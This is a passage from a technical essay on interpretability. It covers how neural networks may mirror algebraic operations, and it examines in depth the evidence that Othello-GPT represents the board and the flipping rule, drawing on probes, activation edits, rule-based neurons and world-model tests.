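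An experimenter could also test whether the circuit multiplies matrices by doubling M(x). In a network that performed true matrix multiplication, this would double the product and therefore every score. In the nine-neuron circuit, doubling the input from x leaves the scores at exactly 2, 0.5 and −1. If the network only has to multiply correctly for the matrices it normally receives, as a defender of the matrix account could argue, then "multiplies matrices" means little more than that the network produces the right matrix from the two it receives.

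Networks may also compose operations without fixed states for the items. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) describes transformers trained on sequences of equations in which a symbol can stand for different group elements in different sequences. The transformers have to infer each symbol's meaning from the other equations in the sequence. They were almost perfectly accurate and could handle groups they had not seen in training. One of their mechanisms copies answers from earlier in the sequence. Since a symbol's meaning changes, its embedding cannot have a fixed place on a circle or a fixed matrix, so any interpretation has to depend on the context.

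### Operations that cannot be undone

In a group, if we know x and xy, we can recover y. We can't always do this with multiplication modulo 6, because 2 × 1 and 2 × 4 both give 2. But multiplication modulo 6 still matches multiplying the remainders modulo 2 and modulo 3 separately. For instance, 4 has remainders 0 and 1, and 5 has remainders 1 and 2. Multiplying the corresponding remainders gives 0 and 2. These are also the remainders of 2, which is 4 × 5 modulo 6.

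Some parts of this system behave like groups. The numbers 2 and 4 are closed under multiplication modulo 6, and 4 acts as the identity, since 4 × 2 = 2 and 4 × 4 = 4. In 2026, researchers trained small transformers on multiplication modulo composite numbers not divisible by any square above 1, and found embeddings organised around groups like this. Within each group, waves like those in the addition network explained much of the scores. The mirroring is therefore partly local, and the network also has to represent which group a number belongs to.

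In *From Groups to Rings*, Zheng, Li and colleagues used interchange interventions to look for similar components. A ring is a system with both addition and multiplication. In arithmetic modulo 6, such an intervention would replace only the remainder modulo 3 and check that the remainder modulo 2 stayed the same. If the answer's remainders were 0 modulo 2 and 2 modulo 3, changing the remainder modulo 3 to 1 should change the answer from 2 to 4.

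Zheng and colleagues studied 11 rings built from numbers modulo 2, 3, 5 or 7, in which the order of multiplication does not matter. Interchange accuracy was at least 0.97 in every network that had learned to generalise. Six of the rings contained non-zero elements that become zero when multiplied by themselves enough times, which makes those rings harder to split into simple parts. When a network made mistakes, they stayed within one component 3.8 times as often as expected by chance. For groups in which order matters, only some of the expected components appeared, though larger networks did better. The interchanges show that the components are separate, but they do not show how the network multiplies within each one.

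Another test asks directly whether embeddings preserve multiplication. For an embedding f, *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra* (2026) looks for a map W, linear in each of its two inputs, such that

f(u × v) = W(f(u), f(v)).

In a transformer, the measure based on this equation hardly changed at the embedding layer as accuracy on new problems improved. The researchers suspect this happened because the network used the same weights to read inputs and produce answers, and they add that the embeddings may have developed some other structure. Since W has to be linear in each input, the negative result doesn't rule out a more complicated transition that satisfies the mirroring equation.

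### From changes in the world to changes in activations

So far the networks have received the operations to be composed as inputs. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, asks whether a change to an object, such as rotating its hue around the colour wheel, corresponds to an operator on a network's activations. Let s be the scene, t a change to it, and E(s) the activations it produces. The operator P(t) should satisfy

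E(t(s)) ≈ P(t)E(s).

Changing the colour and then running the network should give nearly the same activations as running the network and then applying the operator. The operators must also compose:

P(t₂t₁) = P(t₂)P(t₁).

If t₁ rotates the hue by 30 degrees and t₂ by 40, applying both operators in turn should have the same effect as applying the operator for 70 degrees.

Such operators exist only if scenes that the network encodes identically still have identical encodings after the change. Suppose the network receives two numbers, u and v, and keeps only u. It encodes both (3, 5) and (3, 8) as 3. After the numbers are swapped, the encodings should be 5 and 8, but no operator can turn 3 into both. A probe could still read u perfectly, so being able to read a property doesn't guarantee that an operator can transform it. An operator does exist for adding 1 to u, because that change doesn't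 depend on v. When exact operators exist, they must compose in the same way as the changes.

Sun measured how activations in trained vision networks changed as the hue went round the colour wheel. Between 84 and 88 per cent of the variation came from waves that complete one or two cycles per turn, and different shapes shared almost the same planes of rotation. Operators built from this structure predicted the activations for newly rendered images with an error of 0.17 to 0.40 per cent, less than a tenth of the error from assuming that the activations did not change.

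Much of this structure existed before training. On one measure, an untrained network scored 0.976 and a trained one 0.868, so a good geometric match is not evidence that the network learned to represent hue. Operators also became less reliable in later layers. Using a single operator for all starting colours often failed in cases where an operator adapted to the starting colour succeeded.

Geometric measures could also be misleading, because a random operator sometimes scored higher on one than a correctly fitted operator did, even though the random operator ruined the network's later processing. Sun therefore also judges operators by their effects on that processing, which is close to what the use condition requires.

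### Allowing for error

The first of Sun's equations holds only approximately, so we need to define how much error a homomorphism may have. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) does this for systems that receive an action, move between hidden states with certain probabilities, and produce an output.

An exact homomorphism maps each state of a detailed system to a state of a simpler one. For every action, the simpler system must assign each combination of next state and output the total probability of the detailed outcomes that correspond to it. An approximate homomorphism requires only that the distance between the simpler system's probabilities and these totals be at most ε. For example, if two detailed outcomes with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.27 correspond to one simple outcome, the exact probability for that outcome is 0.77. If the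 simpler system assigns it 0.80, the error there is 0.03.

The mirroring equation can be relaxed in the same way by requiring I(g(v1, v2)) to lie within ε of f(I(v1), I(v2)). This requires a measure of distance between items, such as degrees on the colour wheel for hue. For permutations, it may be more useful to report the proportion of pairs for which the equation fails, since when a network outputs one of 120 separate answers, its wrong answers may not be close to the right one.

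Small errors can add up when a system applies its transition repeatedly. If every hue operator were 3 degrees off in the same direction, applying ten in a row would give a result 30 degrees off. Cifuentes shows that the error in a system's predictions stays proportional to ε if predictions further in the future are given less weight.

He also proves that some simple patterns of behaviour have implementations with no approximate homomorphism between them, so allowing for error doesn't guarantee that systems with the same behaviour share a structure. A guarantee is possible for linear systems, whose states are vectors and whose steps are linear maps. If two linear systems behave almost alike and neither has more dimensions than it needs, under suitable conditions both map approximately to a common system, with an error proportional to the difference in their behaviour.

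## Othello: whether the board is represented and drives the moves

Each move in the board game Othello changes the position that earlier moves produced. A network that receives only lists of moves might keep track of the board, or it might pick plausible moves without representing a board. Researchers have studied a transformer called Othello-GPT to find out which it does.

### The rules

Two players, Black and White, place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Letters mark the columns and numbers mark the rows. The game starts with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. All the trapped discs then change colour. A player who has no such move misses a turn.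 The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

If Black opens with F5, the white disc on E5 lies between black discs on D5 and F5, so it turns black. White can reply with D6, F4 or F6. If White plays F6, the disc on E5 lies diagonally between white discs on D4 and F6, so it turns white again.

The list of moves is now "F5, F6". E5 isn't on the list, although it has changed colour twice. If White had played D6 instead of F6, E5 would still be black. The list shows which squares are occupied, because discs never leave the board, but to find out who holds a square we have to apply the rules to every move in turn. Beckmann and Queloz contrast this with chess, where the moves show fairly directly which piece stands on a square. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the moves and the rules together determine a unique board,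 and that whether a move is legal depends on discs all over the board, not just on the previous move.

### Training on lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game. It has eight layers, and its activation vectors have 512 entries. Each move in the input is one of 60 symbols, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Each symbol starts out as a random vector, so the symbols don't initially show that F5 is next to F6, or that there is a board.

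One version of the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller collection of championship games. In the random games, every legal move is equally likely, so the network can predict as well as possible without any strategy by giving each legal move the same probability.

After training on random games, the network's top choice was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. For the version trained on championship games, the error rate was 5.17 per cent. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

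Checking only whether the top choice is legal is a lenient test, because a network can favour a legal move and still give some probability to illegal ones. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the random-games version gave to illegal moves was low for most of the game but rose to 7.1 per cent by move 58.

### Reading the board from the activations

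Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time in every layer. Non-linear probes, which were small networks with one hidden layer, did much better, and their error fell to 1.7 per cent in the seventh layer.

A flexible probe might itself compute the board from whatever record of the moves the activations contain. To test this, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, and its error was about 26 per cent. Training the network had therefore put the board into a form that such a probe could decode.

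The linear probes did even worse than their scores suggest. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that we should compare a probe's score with a floor, the score that simple information in the input already makes possible. For Othello, one floor comes from knowing which squares are occupied. On average over a full game, about 53 per cent of squares are occupied, so a probe that knew which squares were occupied and guessed their colours at random would be wrong about 27 per cent of the time. The linear probes were wrong 20 to 23 per cent of the time, so they had learned little about who held each square.

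Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem was the choice of labels. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. After F5 and F6 it is Black's turn, so the black disc on D5 is "mine" and the white disc on E5 is "yours". After Black's next move, the disc on D5 is still black but becomes "yours", because it is White's turn.

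With these labels, linear probes were 90.9 per cent accurate at the earliest point tested and up to 99.6 per cent accurate in later layers. Linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75 per cent in the same comparison.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between the two sets of labels. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and white otherwise. This conversion is an XNOR, which checks whether two values match, applied to the disc's relative label and the player to move. No weighted sum of the two values can reproduce it, so the non-linear probes could make the conversion but the linear probes could not. The relative labels also suit the task, because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours".

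Nanda and colleagues found further signs of this scheme. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's. Heads in the first layer also pass on which squares have already appeared in the list, and a probe could then tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy.

Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who compares the board to the jet streams in a climate model. The model may have no variable for jet streams, yet a suitable classifier could find them in its output. They reply first that Othello-GPT's board is available in a simple linear form. This makes the comparison less convincing, but a linear pattern could still have no effect on the moves, like the neuron for gender with no outgoing connections. Their second reply, that the board does affect the moves, is stronger because it rests on interventions.

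### Editing the board

After F5 and F6, Black can play C4, D3, E6 or F7. Suppose an experimenter gives the network the same two moves but alters its activations to represent a black disc on E5 instead of a white one. E6 becomes illegal because it no longer traps a white disc. C3 and G7 become legal because the white discs on D4 and F6 now lie between those squares and the black disc on E5. If the network uses its internal board to choose moves, it should now favour C3, C4, D3, F7 and G7. No legal game leads to this board, since White could not have played F6 without flipping E5, so the network can't have learned these moves from an example of it.

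Li and colleagues tested such edits in 1,000 cases with positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 with positions that it can't, changing one square in each case. They adjusted the activations for the latest move in small steps so that the non-linear probe would output the new board, and repeated this in several successive layers up to the last. If the edited board had five legal moves, for example, they took the network's five most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out.

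The network's moves averaged 0.12 errors for the reachable positions and 0.06 for the unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 on the same boards without an edit. Since the two lists are equally long, each illegal move in the network's list means a legal one is missing, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 therefore means at least 94 per cent of the cases had no errors.

Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit. To make a disc "mine", they added a multiple of the linear probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations in every layer. They could also remove a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

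| Change to one square | Errors without an edit | Errors with the linear edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

This result is harder to attribute to the experimenter's method, because the edit always adds a multiple of the same vector for a given square and state, while the vector's effect on the moves has to vary with the other discs. For example, making E5 black lets Black play C3 only if D4 is white. If the vector mixed some other cue with a board direction that has no effect on the moves, it could not produce this result unless the cue itself represented E5.

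Editing one layer was usually not enough to make a change last, because later layers also use the activations for earlier moves, which the edit does not change. In one example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc, and the change lasted only when they repeated the edit in later layers. So the network can recover information about the board after an experimenter overwrites it in one layer.

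Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, repeated the linear edits on 1,000 new cases and also changed several squares at once. Errors were close to zero even with several squares changed. However, they tried many edit strengths for each case, which gives every edit a better chance of success than a single fixed strength would.

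### From squares to legal moves

Li and colleagues also used the edits to measure which squares matter for a particular move. They changed the squares one at a time and recorded how much the probability of the network's top move fell. In the version trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal. When a move trapped several discs in a row, only the nearest trapped disc had a large effect. The rules imply this, because if the second trapped disc belonged to the player moving, the line would be shorter but the move would still be legal.

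Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for neurons that carry out this step. They fitted short decision trees to predict a neuron's activity from the board state. In layer 5 (layers are numbered 0 to 7), these trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many such neurons respond to a pattern along one line, such as an empty square followed by one of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own.

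Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a given square legal. The probability of that move fell by an average of 0.057 when the pattern was present and 0.031 when a different pattern made the move legal. For squares outside the central sixteen, the probability dropped below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases with the pattern and 0.76 per cent of cases without it. The neurons contribute as their rules suggest, but the move usually kept much of its probability, and they conclude that other mechanisms are also involved.

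Most of this evidence comes from the version trained on random games. In the championship version, the non-linear probes never had an error below 9.4 per cent. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and others showing that this version can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another, even when both openings lead to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games differed in both respects. The board representation may therefore depend more on the training data than on the network's design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of several designs on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2, and found that they learned very similar board features.

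### Less reliance late in the game

If the network always computed the board before the legal moves, the board should become readable in an earlier layer than the moves. To test this, Nanda and colleagues found the first layer where the probes got all 64 squares right. They also applied the network's final step, which turns activations into moves, to each earlier layer, and found the first layer where it gave all the legal moves correctly.

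From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared before the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on. The probes also became less accurate near the end. The moves could have appeared first partly because the network doesn't need every square to find them. But the pattern remained when Nanda and colleagues required only 90 per cent of the board, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

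They suggest that simpler cues may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. For example, the network might combine two cues: the square is empty, and the player's own discs surround it. They could not tell whether the network needs an exact board less at this stage or uses other cues because it has trouble keeping the board exact.

The board can still affect the moves after this point. In 1,000 positions after move 30, edits reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. But these edits changed the activations in every layer, so they could override an answer that the network had already reached in some other way. The result therefore doesn't establish how much the network normally relies on the board.

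### Removing the board and looking for another

Even when an edit succeeds, the network may have other representations of the board. Singh and colleagues tested for copies at the end of layer 5. They trained a linear probe for each square on 50,000 games, and the probes were 99.4 per cent accurate on 10,000 others. Two directions are enough to distinguish the three states of a square. The researchers removed these directions from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell to 33 per cent, which they describe as no better than random, and they conclude that the representation of the board is unique.

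The conclusion is reasonable for linear representations at that layer, since the new probes would have regained accuracy if there were a second linear copy. But the test could have missed a copy in a non-linear form, or in the activations for earlier moves. Singh and colleagues also did not run the rest of the network after removing the directions, so the experiment doesn't show whether later layers could rebuild the board.

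An accuracy of 33 per cent is lower than we would expect, even if the network stored each square only once. A probe that always answered "empty" would be right about 47 per cent of the time over a whole game, so 33 per cent is chance only if the three states count equally. The new probes could also have beaten chance by using the stage of the game or the state of nearby squares as clues.

### Why 64 separate detectors would pass

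Together, the probes and edits are strong evidence that the network trained on random games encodes the state of each square and uses it to choose moves. They show the causal sensitivity that the use condition requires. But a much less organised system could produce the same results.

A network could have 64 detectors, one for each square. Each detector would use its own method to compute from the whole list of moves whether its square is "mine", "yours" or "empty", and would record the answer along its own randomly chosen directions in activation space. The directions for E5 would be no closer to those for F5 than to those for A1.

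Probes could read this board easily. Lee and colleagues made artificial activations of almost this kind. They assigned an unrelated random vector to each of the 192 combinations of a square and a state, then added the 64 vectors that described each board. A probe recovered the boards from these sums with 99 per cent accuracy.

The edits would also work. A later stage could check the detectors' outputs against a fixed list of patterns, such as "E6 is empty, E5 is yours and E4 is mine". Counting every playable square, direction and length of line gives 960 such patterns, fewer than the number of neurons in one layer of Othello-GPT. Changing the output for E5 would affect only the patterns that include E5, so the predicted legal moves would change as the rules require, even on boards that no game can reach. The neurons that Singh and colleagues found could be entries in such a list.

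The other two tests don't rule out the detectors either. If each square's state were stored only once, removing its directions would leave no second copy for a new probe to find. Late in the game, simpler cues could determine the moves before all the detectors had finished.

The connections from the represented board to the moves reflect the board's layout, because each pattern in the list joins squares that lie in a straight line. But if we exchanged the directions for E5 and A1 and adjusted all the connections to match, the network would choose the same moves. Similarly, the card that used angles as codes still gave the right sums when we swapped two angles everywhere. These tests therefore don't show that relations among the squares match relations among the directions that represent them.

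The edits also don't show that the network has an internal counterpart of the flipping rule. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes Othello and similar games by a starting board and two rules. A validation rule takes a board to its legal moves, and an update rule takes a board and a move to the next board. The edits test the validation rule, because the experimenter changes the current board and checks which moves the network then predicts. In the mirroring equation, they are good evidence that the step from board to moves matches the validation rule, but they aren't evidence that the step from one board to the next matches the update rule. After F5 and F6, for example, the detector for E5 could read "yours" because of a rule of thumb about the whole move list, even if no earlier state represented a black disc on E5.

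Beckmann and Queloz say that Othello-GPT doesn't treat the state of each square as an isolated fact. The 64 detectors do represent each square in isolation, so this claim needs other evidence, such as the arrangement of the probe directions, which Beckmann and Queloz also discuss. A network could also have features that each represent more than one square. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes earlier studies, including those of Othello, as finding one feature per cell, and reports that a transformer trained on Sudoku represents larger substructures instead.

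## Othello: whether the layout of squares and the flipping rule are preserved

Sixty-four unrelated detectors would pass the tests described so far, so any stronger claim about Othello-GPT needs other evidence. One such claim is geometric mirroring, which means that the network's internal directions are arranged like the squares on the board. Another is step-by-step mirroring, which means that the network gets from each board to the next by steps that match the flipping rule. Either could be true without the other. A network could arrange its directions for the squares in a grid but predict each disc's owner from the list of moves, or it could have no such arrangement and still flip every disc correctly.

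### A grid among the probe directions

A linear probe's direction is a list of 512 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with 512 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the line along which these points spread out most, then the line at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. A plot along the first two or three of these lines keeps as much of the spread as possible in that many dimensions. The method uses no information about the board, so if the points for E5 and F5 land side by side, the probes for those squares must be similar, at least along the plotted lines.

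Li and colleagues plotted the directions from their probes in three dimensions, and the arrangement resembled the board. Beckmann and Queloz repeated the analysis in two dimensions with the linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", and got a clearer picture. Rows and columns formed roughly straight lines, and squares that are adjacent on the board were also adjacent in the plot.

Beckmann and Queloz base an "argument from isomorphism" on this grid. They say an ordinary program might store one square at memory address 1000 and its neighbour at address 5000, and use a separate rule about coordinates to work out which squares are adjacent. Othello-GPT could likewise have scattered its directions at random. Its directions form a grid instead, so its internal structure mirrors the board's, and they treat this as evidence against the sceptic who compares the board to jet streams in a climate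 model.

Many ordinary programs for board games also preserve the layout of the squares, so their contrast with Othello-GPT is less sharp than has been suggested. They store the squares in order as 64 consecutive bits, so that a shift of one place moves every disc one column and a shift of eight places moves it one row. These programs also use the layout, because the same shift finds every square's neighbour in a given direction. The plots are evidence that Othello-GPT preserves the layout, but not that it uses it.

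A control experiment weakens even that evidence. Li and colleagues also trained probes on random linear projections of the moves, which involve no trained network, and the same analysis still produced a weaker, more jumbled board structure. This is probably because a probe for E5 has to give weight to moves near E5, which are the most likely to flip its disc, and a probe for F5 gives weight to many of the same moves. The two probes therefore have similar weights because of how the game works. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge this problem, and also that they did not test whether the network relies on the grid. They conclude only that the match is present in some form.

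Yuan and Søgaard found that the embeddings of moves to nearby squares cluster together. These embeddings are the network's own vectors for the move symbols, so a probe can't have created the clusters. But an embedding represents a move, not the current state of a square. Moves to neighbouring squares often become legal in similar positions, so a network might learn similar embeddings for them without using the distance between the squares.

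### Squares and states as a product

The linear probes use 192 separate directions, one for each combination of square and state, with no built-in relation between "E5 is mine" and "E5 is yours" or "D5 is mine". In a tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky described in 1990, each combination is instead the product of a vector for the square and a vector for its state.

Suppose the vectors for the states are (1, 1) for "mine", (1, −1) for "yours" and (−1, 0) for "empty", and the vectors for two squares are (1, 0) for D5 and (0, 1) for E5. To record that D5 is "mine", we multiply each number in D5's vector by each number in the vector for "mine". This gives a small table with the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). The table for "E5 is yours" has the rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). Adding the two tables gives B, with the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), which records both facts. The score for a square with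 vector r and a state with vector f is then

rᵀBf.

For E5, r picks out the second row, (1, −1). Its dot product with each state's vector is 0 for "mine", 2 for "yours" and −1 for "empty", so the reading is correct.

If E5's vector is instead (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with D5's, the rows of B become (1.6, 0.4) and (0.8, −0.8). The scores for E5 are then 1.2 for "mine", 2.0 for "yours" and −1.6 for "empty". The reading is still correct, but the disc on D5 interferes with it and reduces the lead of "yours" over "mine" from 2 to 0.8. In any code that fits 64 squares into fewer than 64 dimensions, some of the squares' vectors must overlap, and the code's geometry depends on which ones do.

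Lee and colleagues trained probes of this kind on Othello-GPT. A probe with 52 numbers for each square and two for each state read the board with 99 per cent accuracy, with only 58 per cent as many parameters as the separate linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to about the same size without the product structure reduced their accuracy to 85 per cent. A product probe with 64 numbers for each square was just the linear probes written in another form, so the researchers used the smaller probe to study the geometry.

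For each square, they found the squares with the most similar vectors. About 60 per cent of these were its neighbours on the board, and most of the rest lay on the same row, column or diagonal. They then measured how well the number of rows and columns between two squares predicts the similarity of their vectors.

| What the probe learned from | Variance in similarity that board distance explains |
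|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's activations | 54 per cent |
| Real boards, with an unrelated random vector for each square and state | 24 per cent |
| Boards with the state of every square chosen at random | 3 per cent |

The 24 per cent must come from regularities in real games, because the random vectors have no layout. This is the same effect as in the random projections, now measured. Since the random vectors represent the 64 unrelated detectors, the difference between 54 and 24 per cent is evidence that Othello-GPT's directions are related to one another. It is the best evidence so far for geometric mirroring, though board distance leaves nearly half of the variance unexplained.

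A network might give neighbouring squares similar directions only because their states often go together, so this similarity is not evidence that the network uses the geometry. Lee and colleagues used the product form to edit the board, and the predicted moves changed as they should. But each edit replaced a square's state and kept its vector, so it tested whether the square's state matters, not whether its vector's position among the other vectors matters. They explicitly do not claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or has separate components for squares and colours.

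### What changes when Black plays F5

The flipping rule relates one board to the next, and the form of that relation depends on the choice of labels. When Black opens with F5, the disc on E5 turns black and the other discs keep their colors. It is then White's turn, so "mine" means white.

| Square | Colour before | Colour after | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | white | black | yours | yours |
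| D4 | white | white | yours | mine |
| D5 | black | black | mine | yours |
| E4 | black | black | mine | yours |
| F5 | none | black | empty | yours |

The only disc that flipped is also the only disc whose label did not change. As long as the players alternate, this holds for every move. If "mine" is 1, "yours" is −1 and "empty" is 0, then for each square

new label = −(old label + placed + 2 × flipped),

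where "placed" is 1 on the square just played, "flipped" is 1 on each square whose disc the move turned over, and both are otherwise 0. For E5 this gives −(−1 + 2) = −1, and for D4 it gives −(−1) = 1.

The operation that the circuit must mirror can be described as changing the labels of the flipped discs or as changing the labels of all the others. The two sets of labels are interchangeable, so a network whose states satisfy the mirroring equation for relative labels also satisfies it for black and white. The dial's four readings were similarly equivalent. But the choice of labels matters to an experimenter. Someone who watched the probe for E5 and expected a flip to show up as a change would see no change there, but would see changes on three squares that the move did not affect.

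The relative labels also suggest a simpler way to find a disc's owner. A disc belongs to whichever player last placed or flipped it. To label E5, the network only has to find the last move that affected that square and check whether the player about to move made it. Singh and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that linear probes can decode from the activations which discs the latest move flipped. The difficulty is that the discs a move flips depend on the board at that time.

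### Why the network cannot update one board at a time

A person would solve this by updating a board after every move, but Othello-GPT can't do so for a whole game. Beckmann and Queloz explain that an attention head can read the activations for earlier moves only at its own depth in the network, not the outputs of later layers. If each board depended on the finished board before it, every move would need at least one more layer than the previous move. Eight layers would then be enough for about eight moves, but a game can have 60.

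The network seems more likely to work out much of the board directly from the list of moves, using rules that cover many moves at once, than to combine moves in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Combining moves this way could in principle use fewer layers, but the network would have to store a great deal, because each combined step must give the right result for every board that might come before it.

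The mirroring equation therefore can't describe a single mechanism that computes each new board from the previous board and a move throughout the game. It can still relate the board the network represents after a list of moves to the board it represents after the same list plus one move. If probes show that both boards match the true ones, the equation holds automatically, because the true boards obey the flipping rule. In this form, mirroring the rule amounts to representing every board correctly, however the network does it.

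The probes' accuracy is weaker evidence on this point than it seems. An accuracy of 99.6 per cent per square means an average of 0.26 errors per board, so up to about a quarter of the boards could contain an error. Accuracy on most squares is also little evidence about flipping. After the move F5, a probe that swapped the labels, filled F5 and ignored the flip would be right on 63 of the 64 squares, or 98.4 per cent. Reporting accuracy separately for the discs that the latest move flipped would be more informative.

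### Rules for particular squares

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study of a single neuron, describes one rule that the network seems to apply. If the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This often makes sense because A4 is at the edge of the board, and a move there may trap the discs on B4 and C4 against a disc on D4. All three then belong to the player who has just moved, whose discs are "yours" for the next player.

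However, the flipping rule depends on the colours of the discs, and the local rule does not. Suppose Black plays A4 when B4 is white, C4 is black and D4 is white. The move flips only B4. D4 stays white, so it should be "mine" for White, but the local rule pushes it towards "yours". If the network still gets D4 right, something else must outweigh this push. The case study suggests that many similar small circuits together produce the board, but it does not verify this.

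Singh and colleagues place this rule in a layer 1 neuron and credit the discovery to Jennifer Lin and others, who argued in 2024 that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics". The neurons that promote legal moves follow similar rules. For example, *othello gpt 1* (2025) describes a layer 5 neuron that promotes F2 when F2 is empty, F3 is "yours" and F4 is "mine".

To test whether such rules capture what the neurons contribute, Singh and colleagues replaced the rule-like neurons in whole layers with the outputs of the short decision trees they had fitted to those neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the neurons or fixed them at their average activity, accuracy dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

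The evidence is weaker for the part of the network that tracks flipping. Rule-like neurons are most common in layers 5 and 6, where moves are selected, while layers 0 to 4 seem to build the board in a more distributed way. When Singh and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to a flip on G2, two of the four best matches increased the reading of G2 as "yours", as the relative labels require, but the other two did not. They also cite work by Jim Maar on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones and do not follow local rules. The network's representation of the board probably depends on both these circuits and the rule-like neurons.

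### Different lists that reach the same board

However the network builds its board, its predictions should depend only on the position, not on how the players reached it. The move lists "F5, D6, C3, D3, C4" and "F5, D6, C4, D3, C3" end with the same board. In both, D4 turns black, then white, then black again, although it is trapped along different lines. White can then play B3, B5, F3, F4, G5 or G6. If the network allowed G5 after one list but not the other, it could not be choosing moves from the board alone.

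Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into two tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network correctly identifies the continuations that are valid after one but not the other.

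The continuations need to be long, because a network can get nearly every next move right while representing almost nothing about the state. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that keeps no record of the board and always gives the seven columns equal probability is right in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

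They applied the tests to both versions of Othello-GPT and to transformers they had trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. For the taxi networks, a state is the current intersection and the destination. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks. In the table, precision is the share of the network's distinguishing continuations that truly distinguish the states, and recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network identifies.

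| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

All three taxi networks scored nearly perfectly on the usual measures. Almost every turn they predicted was possible, and linear probes read the current intersection correctly at least 91 per cent of the time. But the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the networks' routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. So even if a probe can read the current location, the network may treat two routes to that location differently.

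The compression test is strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations from the network after one sequence, and the network failed if it gave even one of the sampled moves a probability below 1 per cent after the other sequence. The network trained on random walks scored 100 per cent when they looked only one move ahead. Its score of 50 per cent on the full test means that in half of the cases, at least one move in the longer continuations fell below that threshold.

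Players who choose different openings may have different habits, which might explain why the network trained on championship games predicts different moves from the same board, but not why it makes illegal ones. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of its moves with other legal moves chosen at random, it completed only 5 per cent of games without an illegal move. The network trained on random games completed 97 per cent, and 99 per cent with half of its moves replaced. The taxi network trained on shortest routes was just as fragile. When 10 per cent of its turns were replaced by the legal turns it considered least likely, its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 6 per cent.

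These results are the best behavioural evidence that the random-games version's boards follow the flipping rule, since a wrong flip early in a continuation would often lead to a wrong prediction later. They don't show the mechanism, because the network rereads the whole list at each move.

Later work found less evidence of the board when networks learn a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks further on a few labelled games, and examined the labels they gave to other games. A transformer that had already learned Othello gave the same label to move lists with the same board 70 per cent of the time, no more often than one that started from random weights (71 per cent). It was also less likely to give different boards different labels, scoring 0.62 against 0.84 for the transformer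 that started from random weights. In the other four network designs, learning Othello first made the labels for the same board more consistent but different boards harder to separate.

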